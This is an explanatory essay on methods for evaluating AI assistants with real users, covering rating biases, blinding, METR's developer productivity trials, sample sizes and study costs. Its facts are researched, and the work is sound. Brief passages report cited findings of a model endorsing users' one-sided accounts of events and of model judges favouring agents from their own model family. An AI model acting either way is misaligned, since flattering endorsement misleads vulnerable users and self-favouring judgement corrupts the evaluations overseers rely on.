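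The "one of five" result sounds worse than it is, because each combination of model and puzzle had only about 17 people, too few to detect a moderate benefit. TextDavinci also had the highest accuracy overall. TextBabbage is the clearer warning, since it came second for helpfulness but last for accuracy. People still overrate their results with newer models. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that people using ChatGPT performed better but were overconfident. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), their scores rose by about 3 points, and they overestimated those scores by about 4.

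Ratings also depend on what people have heard about a system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models. Participants first read a page describing either their assigned model or a better or worse one, so someone with GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. They then used the model to create an image, write a message applying for a job and invent funny acronyms.

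At the start, people who had read too flattering a description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read too modest a description rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The researchers couldn't exaggerate the best model or understate the worst, so the people with high expectations were using weaker models on average. If ratings had followed ability, those people would have given the lower scores.

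The descriptions had no clear effect on the quality of people's work, which improved with the model's actual ability. Changes in ratings were related to whether the model had met people's expectations and how confident they felt working with it. They weren't related to the quality of the work, but that finding is less certain because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters' scores. The human raters agreed with one another no better. Scores this noisy could hide a real relationship between quality and ratings.

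Expectations also affected how much people edited. On the acronym task, people with high expectations submitted text about twice as similar to the model's wording as people with low expectations did. An evaluator who treated light editing as a sign of a good draft would have been measuring people's trust in the model instead.

Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations beforehand, and they extend the warning to public votes on models. The charity's advisers won't see the models' names, but its managers should also avoid saying which model they hope will win.

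### Outsiders' ratings

An outside reader has no stake in the session, but also didn't experience it. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared ratings from participants and outside readers on the same 1,920 conversations. In an earlier experiment, people had acted out an emotional situation with each of four chatbots, then rated how polite, empathetic, likable and repetitive the chatbot was, how much sense it made, and how good the conversation was overall. Svikhnushina and Pu paid other people, three per task, to read the conversations and answer the same questions. They also had GPT-4 rate the conversations.

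The readers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality. For individual conversations, the readers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the users' own ratings, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4's ratings.

Readers and GPT-4 both matched users' ratings much better when the ratings were averaged for each chatbot, with linear correlations of 0.97 for readers and 0.99 for GPT-4. Readers could therefore tell a good chatbot from a bad one, but were poor at telling which conversations users had liked. Users' ratings also differed between happy and unhappy situations, while readers' ratings showed no clear difference.

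Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that evaluators should prioritize users' own ratings, especially for subjective qualities. They consider a model a reasonable substitute when money is short, if its instructions are calibrated against users' views. Carelessness may explain some of the readers' poor results, since the researchers rejected a quarter of the completed assignments. The users were role-playing, so their ratings weren't those of people in real distress. The GPT-4 result shows that a model could beat paid readers at this task in 2024, but not how well a current model would judge current chatbots.

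In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports suited to a particular scientist. It did well in offline tests with invented users and a model as judge. When 21 real researchers tried it, they were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the offline measures had missed, such as overstating how broadly a claim applied to the user's work.

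Balepur and colleagues then asked four models to predict which outputs the researchers had disliked. They paired each disliked output with two liked ones, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models reliably beat that. The models were general-purpose, with no special training, and all the outputs came from one tool, so a better judge may be possible. But evaluators should check a model's ratings against real users' ratings before relying on the model.

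Checking model judges against people other than the user is not enough. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of people guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option. They agreed with each other 47% of the time and with two model judges 59% of the time. The models did well by that standard, but it measured agreement with other people's guesses rather than with users' own judgements.

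Some qualities need an expert to judge them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had written about their troubles online. They looked for replies that endorsed the writer's version of events, for example by agreeing that a friend had behaved badly. Untrained raters noticed only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The untrained raters also judged replies written in the role of a friend to be about as helpful as replies written in the role of a therapist, even though the friend replies endorsed the writer's view more often. Two model judges largely agreed with the experts. The study didn't test whether such endorsement harms anyone, but it shows that a reader can miss behaviour a specialist would want to know about. Similarly, a volunteer reading the charity's transcripts could miss a legal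 error.

### When the user's own report is the outcome

Users' own answers are still the right measure of whether they enjoyed the work, trust the assistant, feel that a letter is their own or want to use the system again. An accuracy score can't show that those answers are wrong.

Outsiders are poor at guessing what a writer feels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had other people and five language models label the same posts. Agreement with the writers' own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect and 0 for chance), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models did better than the other people on most emotions, but still not well.

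Willingness to continue doesn't depend only on quality, either. In Lee and colleagues' chats with the same four models, users rated TextDavinci above Davinci for fluency, sense and interest, yet they were willing to continue after 91% of replies from each model. Lee and colleagues suggest that Davinci made up for its faults by responding more specifically to what people had said. When asked whether they would talk to the chatbot again, users rated TextDavinci slightly higher (4.09 against 3.80 out of 5), so the wording of the question matters too.

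People may sincerely say they would use an assistant and then forget it exists. Knowing which condition they are in can also bias their reports. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review of medical trials in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefits by 0.56 standard deviations, a large effect in most trials. Advisers will always know whether they have a chatbot, so their ratings are fairer for comparing assistant A with assistant B than for comparing either with the handbook.

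The question should also be about something the person can know. An adviser can say whether she felt confident, but if the charity asks her how many of her answers were correct, it will again learn about her confidence rather than her accuracy.

### When judges should not know the condition

The protocol already hides from the solicitor whether an adviser had the handbook or the assistant. It should be hidden from outside judges too whenever their marks depend on judgement. A solicitor who distrusts chatbots might read a vague sentence as cautious if they knew the adviser had the handbook, but as evasive if they knew the adviser had the assistant.

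Medical research gives the best estimates of how much this matters. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of earlier comparisons, found almost no average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors when it combined objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, however, unblinded assessors made the treatment's odds ratio look 36% more favourable (95% interval 4 to 57%). That figure comes from a single analysis, but *The impact of blinding on trial results* found a bias in the same direction in trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives death from any cause as an outcome that unblinded assessment is unlikely to bias. Call length in the charity's study is similarly safe because a clock measures it.

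Removing the label isn't enough to blind the solicitor, because advice copied from an assistant may have a recognizable style. Someone should put every answer into the same short format before the solicitor sees it. The charity should hide the condition but keep the facts of the case, which the solicitor needs to mark the advice. If the charity wants to know whether advisers checked the assistant's replies, the judge has to see those replies, but still doesn't need to know whether they came from A or B.

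Choosing a model as a judge requires similar care. Bodhwani and colleagues found that model judges favoured agents from their own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. If the charity used a model for a first round of marking, it should choose one from a company that made neither assistant.

### The charity's measures

If the charity reports all of these measures and looks for ones that favour an assistant, chance alone could produce a favourable result. With ten independent measures and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A single primary outcome should therefore decide whether the study succeeded, and there should be few secondary outcomes.

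The primary outcome is the share of cases with correct and safe advice. On a form, the solicitor separately assesses the legal rule, any deadline and the next step, and a case passes only if all three are right. The solicitor also records which errors could lead to someone losing their home, because the charity has already decided not to buy an assistant that produces more dangerous advice. This is the primary outcome because tenants act on the advice, and a satisfied adviser or a quick call does not make up for a missed deadline.

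The first secondary outcome is **minutes per case**, measured from the start of the call until the adviser finishes giving the advice. Cases where the advice was wrong are included. Time matters because other tenants are waiting and because it affects cost. Under the protocol, the charity chooses the cheaper assistant if the two are within 3 points of each other on correctness, and an assistant with a higher subscription price could be cheaper overall if it saves enough of the advisers' time.

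The **second secondary outcome** is which assistant, if any, advisers would choose to use. Each adviser will have worked in all three conditions, so the charity can ask her privately, before anyone sees the results, whether she would rather take next week's calls with A, B or neither. The charity needs to know this because advisers can leave an assistant they dislike switched off, but it shouldn't treat their preference as evidence that the advice was better.

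## Two trials of AI help for software developers at their own work

People who overestimate how much time AI saves on a thank-you message might estimate more accurately for work they have done for years. METR, which compared two Anthropic models on a fixed research task, ran two randomised trials with experienced software developers that bear on this. In both, the developers chose tasks from their own projects, so the results come from real work. Letting them choose caused few problems in the first trial but made the second very hard to interpret.

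### How the first trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which is software whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes. The trial used the AI tools of February to June 2025 and had five steps:

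1. Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and where possible split long jobs into pieces of two hours or less.
2. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss assigned the task to one of two conditions, AI allowed or AI not allowed.
4. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually recording the screen. When the trial allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
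5. The developer submitted the finished change, usually had it reviewed by a colleague, made any corrections and reported the time spent before and after the review.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

Because the developers finalized the list of tasks before the coin toss, AI could not change which tasks the trial counted. Studies that count lines of code or finished pieces of work can more easily give misleading results, since AI can produce wordier code or lead people to divide the same work into more pieces.

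The researchers used the recordings to check whether developers had followed the rules. They found three cases of AI use in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed. In 16% of the 44 recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, the developer did not prompt a model, though most of these developers still used AI autocomplete. The trial therefore measures the effect of permission to use AI, which an employer controls.

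### Why task difficulty enters the calculation

Becker and colleagues wanted to estimate the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

If tasks take 100 minutes on average without AI and 119 with it, S is +19%. A negative S means that AI saves time.

Tasks in the AI group took 34% longer on average, but the tasks randomly assigned to that group were also slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. A difference that size easily arises by chance (p = 0.28), but it still distorts the comparison. Adjusting for it reduces the slowdown to about 22% (1.34 / (116/106) ≈ 1.22).

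The researchers made a more careful adjustment with a regression, a formula fitted to all the tasks at once:

log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the time task i took, AIᵢ is 1 if the trial allowed AI and 0 if not, Fᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and εᵢ is the variation the formula doesn't explain. The coefficient β measures the difference in log time between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without it, for tasks with the same forecast. The researchers converted β to a proportional change in time with S = e^β − 1. Their estimate of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174.

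The forecasts predicted the real times fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 for tasks without AI, so adjusting for them removes much of the variation that comes from some tasks being bigger. If developers had instead rated difficulty after finishing, a task that went badly with AI might have seemed hard, and adjusting for that rating would have removed part of the effect the trial was meant to measure.

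### Slower work that felt faster

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

After using AI for weeks, developers still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time. They overestimated the saving by about 40 percentage points, and three-quarters of them were slower with AI.

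The developers had a fair idea of where AI would help most but were far too optimistic about its average effect. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings, and the slowdown was greater on tasks where they had forecast smaller savings.

The developers may not have noticed because they mistook reduced effort for saved time. The recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work felt easier, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

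### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found support for five, unclear evidence on nine and evidence against six.

Over-optimism is one of the five. AI use was optional, so developers who realised it was slowing them down could have stopped. Another of the five is that these developers already knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar, and several said AI helped most with things they had never done before.

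The remaining three concern the AI's limits in this setting. Developers said it did worse in large, complicated projects. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Finally, the models had no access to information that nobody had written down. For example, one developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older data.

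This evidence is only suggestive, because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each. All the projects were large, so the trial couldn't compare them with small ones. But if familiarity does matter, an adviser at the charity who has answered the same question about damp for ten years might lose time by typing it into a chatbot, while a new volunteer might save time.

### Criticisms and replies

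AI slowed the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference, so unfamiliarity with the tools may not explain the slowdown. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. One person's result is too little evidence to establish that long practice helps, but the trial can't rule it out.

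Some developers also said that taking part had led them to use AI more than was sensible. Results were not clearly different for those who said they used AI as they normally would, so overuse probably isn't the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that developers did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16) and longer code isn't necessarily better. But developers who said their tasks had grown with AI were slowed less than those who said their tasks hadn't.

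The times were self-reported, but this seems to have mattered little. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' reports. Unfinished tasks don't seem to explain the result either, since developers who completed everything assigned to them were 21% slower with AI. The researchers couldn't fully rule out an effect of task order. If developers saved the tasks with AI for when they were tired, those tasks would have taken longer.

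The trial's narrowness is a more serious limitation. The interval almost reaches zero, and it was calculated as if the 246 tasks were independent, even though only 16 people did them, so it is a better guide to these developers than to developers in general. The developers were also experts on mature projects, doing fairly short tasks with models that are now obsolete. Becker and colleagues warned that the result doesn't show that AI slows most developers or that later models would slow these ones.

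### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to keep up with changes in AI tools. By then, more developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval |
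|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR also considered the estimates unreliable, mainly because some people and tasks were missing from the data.

More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. These are selection effects, biases that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

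Even after submitting a task, some developers were less likely to finish it if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made time harder to measure. If a developer spends an hour on one task while an agent works on another, and she records the full hour for both, the trial data will show two hours for work that took one. Developers told METR that they had difficulty reporting their time on each task when working this way.

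METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that more recent models cause "material acceleration", but the trial method is now unreliable. The increase is plausible because the tasks missing from the data were ones that developers expected AI to help with most.

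### How withheld tasks hide the benefit

One developer in the second trial described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks and submits eight, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on these. She withholds the other two tasks, which would each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

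| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight submitted | 16 | 15.2 | 5% |
| Two withheld | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| All ten | 56 | 19.2 | 66% |

The saving measured in the study is 5%, but the true saving across all her work is 66%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it applies only to tasks that enter the study. Recruiting more developers who behave in the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

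METR notes that a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias. In the example, the developer withholds only a fifth of her tasks, but they account for 71% of the hours. Researchers can infer little about the size of the bias from the share of withheld tasks unless they also know how long those tasks are and how much AI would help.

The tasks that developers did submit provide some evidence of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a saving of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a substantial benefit. Developers could therefore still recognise some of the tasks that suited AI, and withholding such tasks would lower the average saving.

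The 66% also depends heavily on the two long tasks, because it is a share of total hours. A regression on logarithms, like the one in the first trial, gives every task equal weight and would report a saving of about 39%, even with all ten tasks included. And if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on either long task by hand, AI let her do extra work of uncertain value rather than saving her those hours.

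The charity's protocol mostly avoids withheld tasks because the charity writes and assigns the cases itself. Advisers could withhold tasks if the charity later let them choose which live enquiries to include. To prevent this, it should log and assign every eligible enquiry before an adviser can leave it out. It should also ask anyone who declines to take part how they use AI now, since a trial without the heaviest AI users could badly understate the benefit.

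### Six alternative approaches

METR listed six ways to continue the research. Each avoids some of these problems but gives something up.

| Approach | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept working without AI and follow the rules | Long projects and gradual changes in how people work; higher pay also costs more |
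| Observational data, such as code records and agent transcripts | Many people and tasks, with work carrying on as usual | A control condition showing what would have happened without AI |
| Questionnaires | Cheap answers about many kinds of work | Measured outcomes, since people misjudge their own gains |
| Fixed tasks | Participants can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best | The variety and background knowledge of people's own work |
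| Evaluations of agents working alone | Repeatable tests that need nobody to give up AI | Evidence about how people direct, check and use the work |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | Statistical power, and probably more of the people who refuse to go without AI |

The last approach would suit a tool that changes how someone works all day, but half the developers would have to work without AI for the whole study. The developers most attached to AI would have even more reason to refuse.

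Fixed tasks are closest to the charity's plan. They prevent participants from withholding tasks, but people can still decline to take part. Comparing two AI models, as METR's pilot did, reduces that problem too.

### METR's results since then

METR has since tried several of these approaches, including a questionnaire. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking 67% less time. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because someone may use AI to build a data dashboard very quickly even though the project hardly needs one.

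There are good reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the first trial was recording a slowdown. The two results come from different people and measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but the survey can't replace a measured comparison.

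METR's *Notes* describe an observational analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff, which it used to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that this kind of estimate is an upper limit because engineers without AI would build less or build something different. The time needed to reproduce their output by hand therefore overstates the time they saved.

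Tests of agents working alone have a different weakness, because their scores don't include the time a developer would spend repairing or replacing changes that pass but aren't good enough to accept. Another METR note, from March 2026, reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models were quickly improving at skills relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

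METR also studied a whole company, Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. A company's pace of progress depends on much more than how quickly each developer finishes a task.

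The newest result, from 30 November 2026, comes from METR's fixed-task pilot, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Everyone worked on the same script, so the pilot doesn't measure the gain across a developer's usual work. None of these later studies repeats the first trial's comparison. Together they make it likely that current AI speeds up many developers, but METR has not yet reliably estimated how much time it saves them on their own projects.

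## Sample size, reliability and cost

METR's first trial had only 16 developers, so its estimate of how much AI had slowed them down was very uncertain. The charity has thirty advisers and can't hire more for a study. Before it books their time, it should work out the smallest difference between the assistants that the study could detect.

### The number of answers

Suppose advisers would get 60% of cases right with assistant A and 70% with assistant B. The charity accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and it wants 80% power to detect a real one. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two shares and p̄ for their average. The number of answers needed for each model is:

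n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With the charity's numbers:

n = [1.96 × √0.455 + 0.84 × √0.45]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Smaller differences between models take many more answers to detect, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 65% from 70% takes about 1,377 answers per model, nearly four times as many as telling 60% from 70%.

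The formula assumes that every answer is independent, as if 356 different people each answered one question. Answers from the same adviser tend to resemble one another because some advisers are better than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of all the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person answers m questions, the required number of answers grows by a factor called the design effect:

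design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With nine questions per adviser and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.8, so the charity would need 356 × 1.8 ≈ 641 answers, or 72 advisers per model. Longer sessions would reduce the number of advisers, but at this ρ the charity would still need 36 per model even with unlimited questions per adviser.

Some researchers avoid the problem by counting people instead of answers. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 participants each made several choices between a personalised reply and an ordinary one, and the power calculation counted each participant as one observation. With 34 people, the study could detect a preference of about 74% or more against an even split. Participants chose the personalised reply 62% of the time, which was below that threshold, so the researchers treated the result as a description of their sample. Detecting a 62% preference would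 take about 134 people.

### What thirty advisers can detect

The charity's protocol needs fewer people because every adviser works in all three conditions. If this design completely removes the effect of differences in ability, the requirement falls to 356 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 320 answers per condition. That is 11 cases per adviser in each condition, but the protocol has only four.

The table compares the two sizes of study, assuming advisers get about 65% of cases right, a call takes 15 minutes and the solicitor needs five minutes to mark it.

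| | 12 cases per adviser | 33 cases per adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per condition | 120 | 330 |
| 95% margin of error on a difference | ±11 points | ±7 points |
| Difference detectable with 80% power | 16 points | 10 points |
| Chance that a useless assistant leads the handbook by 5 points or more | 20% | 8% |
| Advisers' time on calls | 90 hours | 248 hours |
| Solicitor's marking time | 30 hours | 83 hours |

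The smaller study could show whether an assistant is much better than the handbook. In ChatBench, the clear benefits of having a chatbot were between 14 and 29 points. But one model's users outscored the other's by an average of 9 points, and the smaller study would probably miss a difference of that size.

The protocol's decision rule also looks less safe than it did. Under this rule, the charity buys the better assistant if it beats the handbook by 5 points. With 12 cases per adviser, at least one of two useless assistants would pass this test about 30% of the time. The charity might still subscribe after a 5-point lead, since it can cancel, but it shouldn't claim that the study showed the assistant works. It would need the longer study to be more certain.

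### Questions are a sample too

The 12 problems that the charity wrote for its study represent all the calls advisers might receive. Tenants will ring with different problems, and a different set of cases could have favoured a different assistant.

ChatBench shows how much this matters even when no people take part. GPT-4o answered 95 high-school mathematics questions about 50 times each and got 85% right. If those 4,750 answers were independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance error, would be about half a point (√(0.85 × 0.15 / 4,750) ≈ 0.005). Chang and colleagues report 3 points. They treat the questions as a sample from a larger population and add together two kinds of variation across the Q questions:

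standard error = √((average variance within questions + variance between questions) / Q)

Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so reducing it requires more questions. Asking the model each question 500 times would reduce only the variance within questions.

The same applies to people. Suppose assistant B's advantage over A varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, perhaps because B is good on deposits and poor on evictions. With 12 cases, the choice of cases alone adds a standard error of about 6 points (20 / √12), and recruiting more advisers wouldn't reduce it. The margins in the table omit this error, so they are too narrow for a claim about future calls. With 33 different cases, the error falls to 3.5 points, which is another reason to run the longer study.

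When both people and questions vary, researchers often choose the sample size by simulation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) began with a pilot of 57 people. The researchers fitted the results with a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, then replaced the pilot's effects with values they considered plausible for the full study. They generated artificial data for 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 participants and checked how often the analysis found the effects. With 300 participants, it found them more than 80% of the time, so the researchers aimed for 300 and ended up with 304.

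### How large studies are in practice

The 16 human uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000. A study that splits 110 people into two groups and records one success or failure for each person has 80% power to detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

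Studies of how people use computers often have even smaller samples. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a review of user studies at CHI, the field's main conference, and similar venues. In that review, the median sample was 20 people, and three-quarters of the studies had 46 or fewer.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no earlier evidence. Detecting an effect of that size takes roughly 100 to 175 people per group at the usual 5% significance level, and 170 to 300 at the stricter threshold the guidelines set for new claims. Testing whether AI helps one kind of person more than another takes about four times as many people as measuring the overall effect. The charity is therefore unlikely to find out whether new advisers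 benefit more than experienced ones.

A study can have enough people for one comparison and too few for another. *Bloom* (2025) tested an AI system for changing people's habits on 54 participants in two groups. With 27 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only between-group differences of at least about 0.76 standard deviations. Participants improved by 0.59 to 0.75 standard deviations over the study, which was large enough to detect that change, but the groups differed by only about 0.2. The improvement alone doesn't show that the AI caused it, and the study had too few people for the comparison between groups that could have shown this.

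Even a careful calculation gives the wrong sample size if its assumptions are wrong. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial for 90% power, with about 75 people per group, but both they and outside experts expected far more successes than the trial produced. Only 6.6% of the group without AI models completed the main tasks. At that rate, detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 320 people per group. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilots first to get a realistic success rate. The charity could estimate its own rate from each adviser's two practice cases, as long as it looks at them before fixing the number of cases.

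### What ten people can show

Ten people are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects 30% of users, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will run into it (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). For a problem that affects 10% of users, the chance is 65%. Testing with ten people can reveal, for example, that the chat box hides the last line of a reply, or that nobody understands what the assistant means by "protected deposit".

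A study of ten people gives only a rough estimate of how often something happens. If seven of the ten succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Comparing two systems with five people each is even less reliable. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four successes against one would still occur about one time in five.

A small study can still detect a very large effect, particularly if everyone tries both systems. If all ten people do better with the same one, and the order and tasks were balanced, chance alone would rarely produce that result (p ≈ 0.002). But the study still covers only ten people on a few tasks, and it gives only a rough estimate of the benefit.

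### Sources of unreliability

A repeat of the charity's study could give a different answer for six reasons. Some are due to chance, which a larger sample reduces, while others are real changes in what the study measures.

| Source | How to estimate it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Compare the variation between advisers with the variation within each adviser's cases | Have everyone work in every condition; adjust for scores on practice cases |
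| Cases | Compare success rates from case to case | Use more cases, and the same ones in every condition |
| Markers | Have two solicitors mark the same answers separately | Use a detailed form and practise on sample answers |
| Random model output | Send the same message many times | Average repeated replies offline; collect more conversations with people |
| Changes in the model | Send a fixed set of questions throughout the study | Use a fixed version and run all conditions side by side |
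| Changes in users' skill | Give users comparable cases later, with a control condition again | Train everyone first and vary the order of conditions |

Random marking errors increase the number of answers needed to compare two models. Suppose the solicitor marks one answer in ten wrongly, at random. True success rates of 60% and 70% then appear as 58% and 66%. The difference shrinks to 8 points, and the number of answers needed per model rises from 356 to about 577. The guidelines suggest a minimum agreement between markers, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70, which here means that more than 70% of the variation in marks reflects real differences between the answers.

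Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary. Chang and colleagues used the same randomness setting offline as in the chats with people, and collected 50 replies per question, which let them estimate each question's success rate fairly closely. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a single reply gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, while the average of 50 replies has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. In a study with people, each conversation happens only once, so researchers can't easily tell whether a poor result came from chance variation in the model's reply or from a badly worded message. The comparison between conditions can still be fair, because each system's randomness is part of what its users experience.

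Users' opinions can change during a study. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group came to think the models were less helpful, while the control group increasingly believed that models would have helped them, so a one-week trial would have recorded different opinions from both groups.

### What studies cost

ChatBench's participants worked for about 25 minutes each and could earn up to $1.30 in bonuses. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the developers' working time, which totalled about 493 hours (143 / 0.29). *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help without being asked, paid 32 university participants €12 each.

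| Evaluation | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, people | 650 × ($5 + up to $1.30) | Up to $4,095 |
| Becker and colleagues | 493 hours × $150 | About $74,000 |
| *Sensing What Surveys Miss* | 32 × €12 | €384 |
| Chang and colleagues, models alone | 118,717 answers × an assumed 1 cent | About $1,190 |

ChatBench's main study cost at most 70 cents per answer given with the chatbot, while METR's trial cost about $300 per task. Most of the difference comes from the participants and the length of the work. Anyone can attempt a ChatBench question, such as a school mathematics problem, in two minutes, but a METR task, such as fixing a bug in a million-line project, requires someone who knows the project.

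A study costs more than its payments to participants. Pilots for ChatBench added up to $878, and none of these figures include recruitment website fees or the researchers' time. Excluding participants can also be expensive. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had to recruit 551 people to get the 340 eligible participants it needed. Exclusions were especially common in the group working without AI support, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

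Long trials take far more of people's time. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours for all 153 people. Running the same trial with 320 people per group would take nearly 95,000 hours.

Offline tests also cost money, mainly for writing and checking the answer key, but the charity has already paid for its 200 approved answers. Running both models ten times on every enquiry would take 4,000 calls, or $40 at the same assumed price. It makes sense to run these tests first and save the advisers' time for models still under consideration.

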